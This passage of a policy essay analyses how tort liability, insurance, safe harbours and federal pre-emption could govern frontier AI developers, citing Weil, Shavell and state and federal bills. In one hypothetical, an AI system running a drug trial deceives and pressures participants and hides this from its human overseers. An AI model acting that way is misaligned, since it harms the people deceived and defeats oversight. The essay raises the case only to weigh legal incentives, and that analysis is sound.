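where *B* is the burden of taking the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident and *L* is the loss it would cause. For a precaution that only reduces the risk, *P* is the reduction. If a $20 million filter would cut the chance of a $5 billion harm from 1% to 0.2%, it prevents $40 million of expected harm, and a developer that leaves it out is negligent. If the filter costs $60 million, the developer can leave it out and owe the victims nothing.

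Juries seldom get numbers this clear. The victim usually has to name a precaution that would have prevented the injury and persuade the jury that a reasonable company would have taken it. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, law professor Gabriel Weil's summary of his own proposal, argues that this will be extremely difficult with AI, partly because courts do not count "don't build it" as a reasonable precaution. If nobody knows how to make a certain kind of model safe, a developer that takes every known safety measure is not negligent.

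Ramakrishnan is less pessimistic about cases where a model has behaved outrageously, since lawyers can demand the company's internal documents and will often find something. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch before a Google product. No court has tested that allegation yet, but a safety plan or transparency report would be unlikely to contain such a detail. To spare victims some of the work of finding evidence, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts let a jury infer negligence from a clear malfunction alone.

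Negligence law generally covers physical injury and property damage, but it covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, however careless the company was. If a developer's carelessness lets its sales agent defraud a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against the developer. Businesses that lose revenue in a cyberattack but suffer no property damage could face the same obstacle.

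### When somebody else misuses the model

In many of the worst scenarios, a criminal uses the model to hurt people. The victims then have to show a connection between the developer's carelessness and the crime, which can fail at two points.

Victims who sue must first show that the attack would not have happened, or would have done less harm, without the developer's failure. This is hard to prove if the attacker could have got the same help from a rival's model. It may also be hard to learn that a model was involved. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses AI to steal someone's bank login, where the victim can see that the account is empty but not that AI was used.

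A court may then treat the criminal's act as an "intervening cause" that ends the developer's responsibility. Courts now tend to do this only if the developer could not have foreseen the misuse. Developers would struggle to call a biological attack unforeseeable, because they have been warning about it for years in their own safety plans. But judges have some freedom, and they have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such lawsuits would be bad for society. Van der Merwe and his co-authors expect states to disagree about AI as they have about guns.

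There are good reasons not to hold a developer responsible for every misuse. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner uses the lessons to break into a digital wallet. Hardly anyone would make the developer pay, just as courts do not make car dealers check that their customers have driving licences. The case for liability seems stronger if the developer skipped a cheap safeguard against a danger it had identified. Courts can distinguish these situations under negligence law, but the line between them will be unclear until more cases have been decided.

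AB 316, a 2025 California law, bars defendants, including AI developers, from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

### Product liability in the United States and Europe

Under product liability law, someone hurt by an exploding bottle can recover by proving that the bottle was defective and that the defect caused the injury, without having to find out which factory worker was careless. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing flaw, an unsafe design or inadequate warnings. A model that encourages a user to harm himself would most likely count as defectively designed. In some states, the victim could win by showing that the model was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Other states weigh the design's risks against its benefits, which makes the test similar to negligence.

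American law has not settled whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let a lawsuit over a teenager's death proceed against Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot service, and was willing to treat the chatbot as a product. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four others, so no higher court will review the ruling. A bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would resolve the question by letting people sue AI developers under product liability principles, but it has not passed.

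Even if every state accepted that models are products, product liability would not cover much of what worries legislators, because it applies to things a company sells or distributes. It would exclude a stolen model, or one that causes harm while the developer is using it internally, and it might exclude many models whose weights the developer gives away. Negligence law can cover all of these cases, which is one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for preferring it.

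The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985, treats software as a product and covers software and AI systems that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. To make this proof easier, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

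The directive is stricter on misuse than much American law. It does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party also contributed to the damage, for example by exploiting a security flaw. The victim still has to show that the product was defective, and a criminal's abuse of a model does not by itself make the model defective.

The directive would be less useful after a catastrophe than this suggests. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital or power company could not recover its own losses. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to personal property or data, but not for purely financial loss. In most member states, a company can also avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That defence could matter a good deal for a new kind of model whose abilities surprise even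 its developer. The European Commission also proposed a directive to help victims of AI in ordinary negligence cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* starts from two old examples in which a neighbour must pay for harm however careful he was: his dynamite showers someone with rubble, or his pet tiger bites off someone's hand. Courts apply this rule to uncommon activities that remain very risky even when people take reasonable care. The victim has to prove only that the activity caused the harm and that the harm came from what makes the activity dangerous.

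Training and releasing a model that nobody can reliably control seems to fit the rule, and Weil thinks courts could extend it to cover this. They would have to overcome two usual limits. Judges generally apply the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, so it covers the person who sets off dynamite but not the shop that sold it. A victim could argue that a developer running a model on its own servers has not handed it over as a seller would. Judges also exclude common activities, and building models with dangerous abilities will be harder to call uncommon as more companies do it.

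Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that strict liability should not be limited to uncommon activities. A common activity can be as dangerous as a rare one, and negligence law lets people do too much of either.

Ramakrishnan objects that a developer collects only part of the benefit its models provide, but under strict liability would pay for all of the harm. For example, a model's answers about safe doses of a common medicine might help thousands of people, while one person uses them to take an overdose. A developer that must pay for every such case may train the model to refuse these questions. Shavell and Weil reply that governments should subsidise the benefits and still charge for the harm. But a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision, because it would receive the money whether or not the model answered questions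 about medicine.

This is a strong argument against strict liability for everything a model does. It is much weaker for help with biological weapons, where the public loses little if a model refuses too often. Cyberattacks fall in between, because the ability to find software flaws is useful both for repairing them and for exploiting them. A legislature could therefore reasonably impose strict liability for one catastrophic risk and apply a negligence standard to another.

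### Four tests for choosing between liability and regulation

Economists have a standard way of deciding when to rely on lawsuits and when to regulate in advance. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two on four points.

Liability has the advantage when companies know more about the risk than officials do, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company. Frontier developers know more about their own models, but officials may know more about the people who would misuse them, such as which terrorist groups are trying to obtain a pathogen. A developer that underestimates that threat will take too little care even if it expects to pay for every injury.

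Liability also gives a company a reason not to learn more about a danger, since whatever it writes down can become evidence against it. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the most serious defects of relying on lawsuits, because society depends on developers to discover these risks. Safety plan mandates partly correct it by requiring developers, to some extent, to look for them.

One test for choosing between liability and regulation is whether the company could pay for the harm. A developer can pay for one death or a few hundred damaged computers, but not for a pandemic. The test therefore favours liability for ordinary accidents and regulation for the disasters that safety plan laws address.

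A company may avoid a lawsuit if its victims are scattered, cannot trace the harm or have each lost too little to hire a lawyer. Small frauds committed with AI fit all three conditions. Victims of a catastrophe would easily find lawyers, but the lawyers might be unable to show which model the attacker used. A final judgment can also take years or even decades, and a developer racing to release its next model may give little weight to a payment so far in the future.

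Liability usually costs less to run than regulation where there are thousands of companies and few accidents, because courts become involved only after harm, while regulators have to supervise even companies that never hurt anyone. Lawsuits are expensive, though. Shavell's survey cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on lawyers and other costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. There are eight or fewer large frontier developers, so supervising them is also cheap compared with what is at stake, and running costs give little reason to prefer either approach.

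The four tests support using both liability and regulation. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows that when companies face a real threat of damages, the state can set its minimum standard lower than it otherwise would, because the riskier companies will do more than the minimum to protect themselves. When the threat is too weak to have that effect, the standard has to be as high as if there were no liability. Legislators who defend a weak safety plan law by saying that victims can always sue are relying on the first case, but the largest disasters are closer to the second.

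### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

In Shavell's model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, *q* is the chance that victims sue successfully, *h* is the harm and *y* is what the company owns. The term min(*h*, *y*) means the smaller of the two. A company cannot lose more than it has.

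In a hypothetical case, a developer has $100 billion in assets and a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an accident, and the victims would certainly sue and win.

| Harm if the accident happens | Expected harm to the public | Expected payment by the company |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $100 million |

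In the last row, the company bears a tenth of the risk it creates. If a $300 million safeguard would remove the danger completely, the public would gain $700 million overall. But the company would be spending $300 million to avoid an expected loss of $100 million, so it would do better financially to take the risk. If victims had only an even chance of winning, the company would spend no more than $50 million on a safeguard.

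The company also has no financial reason to make a huge disaster smaller. A plan for switching the model off quickly might reduce the damage to the public from $1 trillion to $200 billion, but the company would be bankrupt either way.

Strict liability can make a company owe damages, but it does not ensure that the company can pay them. The Japanese utility TEPCO had strict and unlimited liability for the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster. The Japanese government estimated the cost of compensation and clean-up at more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion. TEPCO could not have paid this, and the government took control of the company and financed most of the compensation.

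The leading AI companies are much richer than most defendants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) found that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly survive a sudden $20 billion liability, while Anthropic and several smaller companies might have gone bankrupt, and OpenAI's survival was uncertain. The leading start-ups have since become far more valuable, but a high share price does not give a company cash to pay claims, and the price would collapse after a catastrophe, just when the victims needed to be paid.

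### Weil's proposal to punish near misses

If a court cannot make a company pay after a catastrophe, it could charge the company for the risk beforehand. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes combining strict liability with punitive damages, which go beyond what the victims lost. Courts would award punitive damages when a model causes a modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic.

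Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from the humans in charge. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A jury finds that using such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

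A developer that expected such awards would have a reason to reduce the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, even though it could never pay for one. It would also have to search for new safety methods, since it would owe the money even if it had followed every accepted practice. Weil prefers this to detailed regulation, which tends to enforce methods that companies already know.

Existing law makes it hard to use punitive damages this way. They normally require malice or recklessness, so a company that was merely unlucky would not normally owe them. The US Supreme Court has also said that awards more than nine times the victims' actual losses will rarely be constitutional. In Weil's example the ratio is 200 to 1, and at nine to one the company would pay only $90 million for a $2 billion risk. Weil thinks state courts could change the malice or recklessness requirement but that legislation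 is more likely to do so. A legislature could not overrule the limit on the ratio, because it comes from the Constitution, though the Court might accept a higher ratio for an award tied to a measured risk.

A jury would also have to estimate the 0.2%. If the true figure were 0.02%, the right award would be $200 million, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten. Weil answers that regulators have to make the same guess when they decide how strict to be, and that a jury makes it later, when the system's failure has provided some evidence of how dangerous it is. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers licensing, but a regulator can revise a bad estimate the next year, while a company has to pay the damages based on a jury's estimate.

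The scheme depends on near misses. If only one dangerous system in ten causes a small harm that leads to a lawsuit, the developer of a dangerous system can expect to pay, on average, a tenth of the $2 billion. Courts could multiply the award by ten to compensate, as Shavell recommends when injurers often escape liability, but $20 billion might itself bankrupt a smaller developer. Weil concedes that liability would work poorly if developers expected few warnings before a catastrophe.

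A developer might also learn to prevent the small accidents without preventing the large one. For example, it could train a model to behave well in clinical trials without changing its tendency to deceive people. In the discussion of his summary, Weil accepted this danger and said that punitive damages should depend heavily on how closely the small harm is connected to the large one. A jury would need to understand the model well to judge that connection, and even the model's developers often don't yet understand it that well.

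By February 2026, Weil was presenting compulsory insurance as a third part of the framework, according to Harvard Law School's talk announcement, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). No state has adopted it.

### How a safety plan can help or hurt a company in court

None of the three state safety plan laws gives victims a right to sue a developer for breaking its plan, and the penalties a state can seek do not compensate victims. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost its liability provisions before it became law, after lobbying by the technology industry. Victims therefore have to bring an ordinary tort claim, and California itself relied on nuisance law when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. A developer's plan can still be important evidence in such cases.

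Suppose a developer's plan promises to monitor users' accounts for signs of weapons research. The company switches off the monitoring for one large customer to save money, and an employee of that customer uses the model to make a poison. The victims could use the plan to show that the company foresaw this kind of misuse, which makes it harder for the company to put all the blame on the poisoner. The promise also suggests the company thought monitoring was affordable, which matters when a jury compares the cost of monitoring with the risk.

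The breach could be even stronger evidence of negligence because the state requires companies to follow their plans. Van der Merwe and his co-authors note that courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm. California courts can presume negligence in such cases. But here the company wrote the standard, which legislators normally do in a safety statute. A judge might hesitate to treat a cautious company's ambitious promise as a legal minimum when a rival that promised nothing would not be held to the same standard. No court has ruled on this yet.

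A company that followed its safety plan can offer that as evidence of reasonable care. This would not be a complete defence unless a legislature made it one, because courts usually regard compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient. Following industry custom is not enough either. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand heard a case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device.

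*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) applies the same principle to AI. American courts ask what practice is reasonable, not merely what is common, so voluntary standards such as the federal government's AI Risk Management Framework may already carry legal weight. Published safety plans could have a similar effect. If five developers promise to test for a certain danger and a sixth does not, people harmed by the sixth can cite those plans to argue that it should have. Liability could therefore supply some of the minimum standard that the state laws leave out, though only after someone has been hurt.

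The same prospect gives companies another reason to keep their plans vague. A weak plan can also hurt a company in court, but it may be easier to defend than a strong promise the company broke.

### When an insurer can act as a regulator

Legislators could require a developer to carry liability insurance, as most American states require of drivers. Victims would have another source of compensation, and the insurer would have a reason to supervise the developer.

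An insurer that could see exactly how careful a company was would charge a premium equal to the expected harm plus its own costs. In the testing example at the start, spending $10 million on testing would cut the developer's premium from $40 million to $15 million, so the developer would do it. If the insurer cannot see how careful the company is, insurance weakens the company's incentive to take care, because it pays the same premium whatever it does and has less to lose from an accident. Economists call this moral hazard.

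Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not pay for the research. He describes when insurers' supervision of their clients is likely to outweigh the moral hazard. Insurers have sometimes written safety codes, inspected their clients and paid for research into safer equipment. In other cases they charged too little to win customers, or encouraged clients to comply only superficially and hide information. Trout thinks insurers can contribute most on rare disasters that hurt outsiders, because a company's customers already punish it for frequent faults in its product.

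Developers have almost no insurance for those disasters. Their general policies probably cover many small accidents, although insurers have begun to add exclusions for AI. The same policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payout for any one event.

Trout thinks an ordinary insurance mandate would change little, because companies would buy the cheapest policy that satisfied it. He recommends a mandate covering only catastrophic risks, with a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its clients. Competing insurers might win business by asking fewer questions, as auditors can. A single insurer could learn from incidents at every developer and spend heavily on expertise. Trout would also forbid "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they insure, because a developer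 would then be supervising itself.

A mutual insurer would still belong to the companies it supervised. Each would want the others to be careful, since all of them would pay for an accident. But they might also agree to supervise one another leniently, and all of them would dislike a rule that slowed every developer down.

The amount of cover is the larger problem. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion. If the developer with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage bought that much, the fair premium would be $20 million, while the expected harm would be $1 billion. A $1 trillion disaster would cost the insurer the same as a $20 billion one, so the insurer, like the company it insures, has no financial reason to consider damage beyond what it would have to pay.

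The order of payment also matters. If the insurer pays the first $20 billion, a developer that causes a $15 billion accident might lose almost nothing. Weil would have the insurance pay only after the developer had used up its own assets. The developer would then still have a reason to guard against smaller accidents, and victims of a larger one would have $120 billion to share instead of $100 billion.

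Trout himself doubts that limited assets are the main reason developers take risks. He thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much the same even if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because they believe they are in a race for an enormous prize. If he is right, the case for liability as a whole is weaker, because liability works by making companies afraid of losing money. Compulsory insurance would still have some effect, because a developer that no insurer would cover could not legally release its model. This resembles licensing, with an insurer in place of the state, and Weil admits that it makes his proposal partly a form of advance regulation.

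### The nuclear precedent

The United States has combined insurance with liability for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers were unwilling to cover the full cost of a reactor accident, and utilities would not build reactors without cover. Congress required the utilities to buy insurance and limited their liability beyond it.

Today the operator of a large reactor site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess, up to roughly $160 million for each reactor. Together the two layers provide about $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has to decide how to compensate any remaining victims.

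The shared layer gives every owner a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. A mutual that insures the plants themselves considers those grades when setting premiums. This is close to what Trout wants for AI. It is hard to tell how much of the industry's good safety record since then is due to this arrangement, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed and inspected the same plants throughout.

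Copying the shared layer would be harder with so few AI developers. The nuclear scheme divides the cost of an accident among more than 90 reactors. Eight AI developers would each have to pledge $12.5 billion to create a $100 billion fund, which is a tenth of the trillion-dollar loss. The richest could afford it, and the pledge would give them a strong reason to watch each other.

Weil opposes capping AI developers' liability the way the law caps nuclear operators' liability. He argues that a cap may be tolerable for reactors because engineers know how to make them safe and regulators can require it. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the safety of a much more capable AI model, so he wants developers or their insurers to bear as much of the extreme risk as possible. Even without a cap, they could pay only up to the value of what they own, and the public would bear any losses beyond that.

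## Offers to exchange safety plans for relief from lawsuits or state laws

Congress capped the liability of nuclear operators and made them buy insurance in return. Some AI bills propose a similar exchange, in which a developer must write a safety plan and the government either limits the public's right to sue the developer, through a safe harbour, or overrides state laws, through federal pre-emption. The content of the plan matters much more in these exchanges, because the plan replaces other protections instead of adding to them.

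### Protection from lawsuits

In 2025, early drafts of California's SB 813 offered AI developers a safe harbour. Private organisations designated by the attorney general would have certified models, and a developer could have used the certificate as a defence if a certified model injured someone or damaged property. Legislators dropped this protection, so an audit is only one piece of evidence under the final act.

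The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a bill introduced in February 2026, would free a developer from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that does something criminal without meaningful human intervention. A developer would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but not if it was only careless. In return, the developer would have to publish a safety plan, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release.

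Leading developers could meet these conditions with almost no extra work. The plan needs only a high-level summary of seven topics, including "potential actions the developer may take" when a model reaches a threshold. A developer with a similar plan could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the European Code of Practice, which OpenAI had already signed, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. Another clause accepts compliance with a similar law in another state, so a company might qualify by obeying California's SB 53, which it must do anyway. Because the bill mentions following the plan only before release, a company that switched off its promised monitoring a month after release could argue that it was still protected.

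OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). OpenAI said the approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law does not usually require people harmed by highly dangerous activities to prove intent or recklessness, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI is involved. Gabriel Weil, who wants stricter liability for developers, called the bill "pretty indefensible".

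PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that SB 3444 had reached a Senate committee, which had a deadline of 24 April. In July Illinois enacted SB 315, which OpenAI also endorsed. SB 315 still lets victims sue for ordinary negligence, which SB 3444 would have blocked.

### What a protected developer has left to lose

Suppose a developer that has met the condition for protection is considering one more safeguard, which would cost $40 million. It would cut the chance of a $20 billion accident from 0.9% to 0.4%, preventing $100 million of expected harm. The developer's decision depends on how likely the victims would be to win in court if it went without the safeguard. The odds below are invented, but their ranking is realistic.

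| Legal effect of meeting the condition | Victims' chance of winning | Expected damages from omitting the safeguard | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | $60 million | Yes |
| Evidence of reasonable care | 50% | $50 million | Yes |
| Presumption of reasonable care, which victims can rebut | 30% | $30 million | No |
| Immunity unless the developer was reckless | 2% | $2 million | No |

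A developer with near-immunity has almost no financial reason to do more than the condition requires, however cheap or useful the extra measures would be. It might still take them to protect its reputation.

SB 3444 would also create a financial incentive to let a disaster grow past the bill's threshold. If a careless developer's model helped someone kill 99 people with a nerve agent and injured nobody else, the developer could owe full compensation, or $990 million at $10 million per death. If 100 people died, it would owe nothing. A developer that deliberately let the death toll rise would lose its protection, but one that responded a little slowly might not.

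SB 3444 would also shield developers from liability for many accidents above $1 billion, including some that liability could help prevent. The richest developers could pay for a $5 billion accident, and fear of having to pay gives them a good reason to prevent it. Liability deters poorly when a disaster would cost far more than the company owns, so waiving it for a trillion-dollar pandemic loses less than it seems to.

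A safe harbour might still encourage companies to look harder for dangers and write more down, since they would have less to fear from those records in court. A legislature that cannot pass compulsory audits could also use the protection to persuade developers to accept voluntary ones. But the exchange is only worthwhile if the condition for protection requires roughly as much care as a court would. An independent certifier that can refuse or withdraw a certificate might require that much, but a plan the company writes for itself probably won't. A presumption of reasonable care is safer than immunity, because victims could still win by showing that the company had skipped an obvious precaution or hidden something from the certifier.

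### What the White House has done

President Trump's administration has opposed state AI laws since 2025. Congress considered a ten-year pause on them that year, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. It also reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing and future state laws.

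The administration became more worried about safety in April, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reported to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which developers would release such models only "after they've been proven safe", which would have come close to licensing.

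The order Trump signed in early June, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, set up only a voluntary framework. Developers who take part give the government access to certain models before release so it can assess the risks to national security and cybersecurity. By then the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Nothing in a voluntary scheme requires a developer to delay a release after a bad result.

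The government also used a compulsory power on 12 June, when it issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, according to CSIS. So federal officials can already restrict a model in some ways, although export controls concern who may use it, not whether it is safe.

A national rule that overrides state safety plan laws requires an act of Congress. None of these measures displaces a state law by itself, because the task force would have to persuade a court and a voluntary framework creates no federal duty that could replace the state's.

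### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI proposed such an act on 2 June 2026 in a blueprint for federal regulation. It had sought something similar from California a year earlier. In a letter to Governor Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI asked the state to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules.

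The blueprint proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress would nationally adopt the common rules that states have tried out for frontier AI, then bar states from regulating "the same frontier safety risks". Congress would start from the laws of California, New York and Illinois, including the yearly audit that only Illinois requires. States could still make rules on other subjects, such as protecting young people.

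OpenAI would also have CAISI evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. None of the three states has such an evaluation. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not stop a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

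In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that this rule would bind developers least when CAISI was busiest. She suggests giving a late evaluator a limited extension instead. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic published a stricter one that would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

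Khan's main concern is that pre-emption could leave developers for some time with neither working state laws nor a working federal one. Congress can pre-empt state laws on the day a bill takes effect, but CAISI would need years to develop tests for risks such as loss of control and to certify enough auditors. Definitions can take years too. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

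The blueprint also says that liability rules should not provide "blanket safe harbors". OpenAI had backed SB 3444 less than two months earlier. The company could argue that the bill was not a blanket safe harbour, since reckless developers would remain liable. As Khan notes, Congress would still have to decide whether following the federal rules protects a developer in court or only counts as evidence of care. A law based on the blueprint could therefore offer developers relief from both lawsuits and state laws.

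### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Two days after OpenAI's blueprint, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would stop states from making or enforcing any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

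The draft would leave in place state laws of general applicability, which should include ordinary negligence and the nuisance law that California used to sue OpenAI. It would also leave in place laws on what happens after deployment, such as rules for companion chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the three safety plan laws to be the most affected, but warns that many state laws do not clearly separate development from deployment. For example, a rule about how a chatbot interacts with children might force its developer to train the model differently.

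The draft would replace the state laws with a federal duty for large developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan. It is stricter than those laws on some points and weaker on others.

| | State safety plan laws | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days |
| Incidents that have hurt nobody | Only some cases of deception by a model | Covered, but the definition leaves out deception |
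| Outside audits | Illinois only, yearly from 2028, on compliance | Every six months, on compliance and on whether safeguards are adequate |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation |
| Filing of ownership and business details | New York and Illinois | None |

The daily penalty would be an improvement on state law if courts treat a long breach of state law as a single violation. Suppose a developer would gain $40 million by releasing a model four weeks before a promised safeguard was ready. Under the draft it could owe $28 million, which is less than the gain but far more than the $1 million for a single state violation. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the federal penalty may be weaker in other cases, since a state might be able to count several violations in one day.

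Slow licensing could undo the improvement in audits. If the draft became law on 1 January 2027, it would block the Illinois audits due to begin on 1 January 2028. The first federal audits would be due by then, but only federally licensed organisations could do them. If licensing took two years, no American law would require a frontier developer to have an audit in 2028.

On 23 July the same two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes it as part of the same framework. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), a Commerce Department official would write rules on the minimum a safety plan must contain, which would answer the objection that SB 53 has no minimum. The bill would also let the government order restrictions on a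 model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty for violating such an order would be $10 million a day per violation, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order.

In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. That would probably block California's AB 1 and SB 27, the bills on resident evaluators and on limits to AI research. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that this pre-emption would start immediately and never expire, while the market for licensed auditors would take years to set up. The group also fears that loose drafting could override state laws protecting patients and consumers, and criticises the bill for letting developers decide whether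 a high-risk model's benefits justify releasing it.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the FRONTIER Act after it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees approved 11 other or related AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January unless the current Congress passes it. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written after the Democrats' gains in the November elections, Smith (2026) expects the mixture of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

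### A national ceiling or a national floor

Supporters of pre-emption usually argue first that complying with different state laws is costly. Representative Erin Houchin, who backs both bills, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" that would hold American companies back, in a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. So far there are three safety plan laws, with the same thresholds and nearly the same ten topics. The law firm Crowell & Moring says they have already effectively created a national standard. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue can also afford the expense of sending incident reports to three offices.

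Consistency will become a stronger argument for relief from state laws if those laws diverge. California might order a developer to suspend a model while federal agencies were relying on it to find flaws in their networks. New York's new office could write rules that conflict with California's. Illinois lawmakers evidently had the same concern about local rules, since SB 315 displaces them and reserves the regulation of AI to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

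The best argument for a federal law is that the federal government has expertise a state emergency office lacks. It has classified intelligence on weapons programmes and foreign hackers, and specialists who can judge whether a model would help them. But Congress could have federal specialists test models without forbidding California to require an audit, so this argument supports a federal role more than it supports pre-emption.

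The main danger of a single federal rule is that it may become a ceiling, barring states from requiring more than they and the companies already accept. Illinois restored the audits that California had dropped, and drafts in Congress then took up the idea. If Congress had frozen state AI laws in July 2025, California could not have enforced SB 53, Illinois could not have added its audit requirement, and OpenAI would have had much less to copy in its blueprint. CSIS argues that Congress should use these state experiments to inform federal law instead of treating them as an obstacle to it. A ceiling would end the experiments just after Congress had benefited from them, and a company that wanted weaker duties would need to persuade only one legislature.

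A federal floor would let states require more than the federal minimum, as they can with the minimum wage. If Congress set a 15-day deadline for incident reports, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. A weak federal duty would do little harm as a floor, but under a ceiling no state could require more than that duty.

But a floor would not give developers one set of rules, and the strictest state could end up setting the rules for everyone. A developer is unlikely to build a separate model for California, so a safeguard or delay required there would affect users in Texas, who cannot vote for California's legislators. This is a serious objection to rules that delay a release, but a much weaker one to rules on incident reports, audits and penalties, because a stricter rule of that kind in one state has almost no effect on people elsewhere.

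Congress could therefore let only the federal government decide whether to stop a model, and set minimum standards for everything else that states could exceed. It could also delay any pre-emption until enough auditors had licences and CAISI had shown that it could test models on time. Developers would have to follow the state laws for longer, but they are already preparing to comply.

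## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 under each approach

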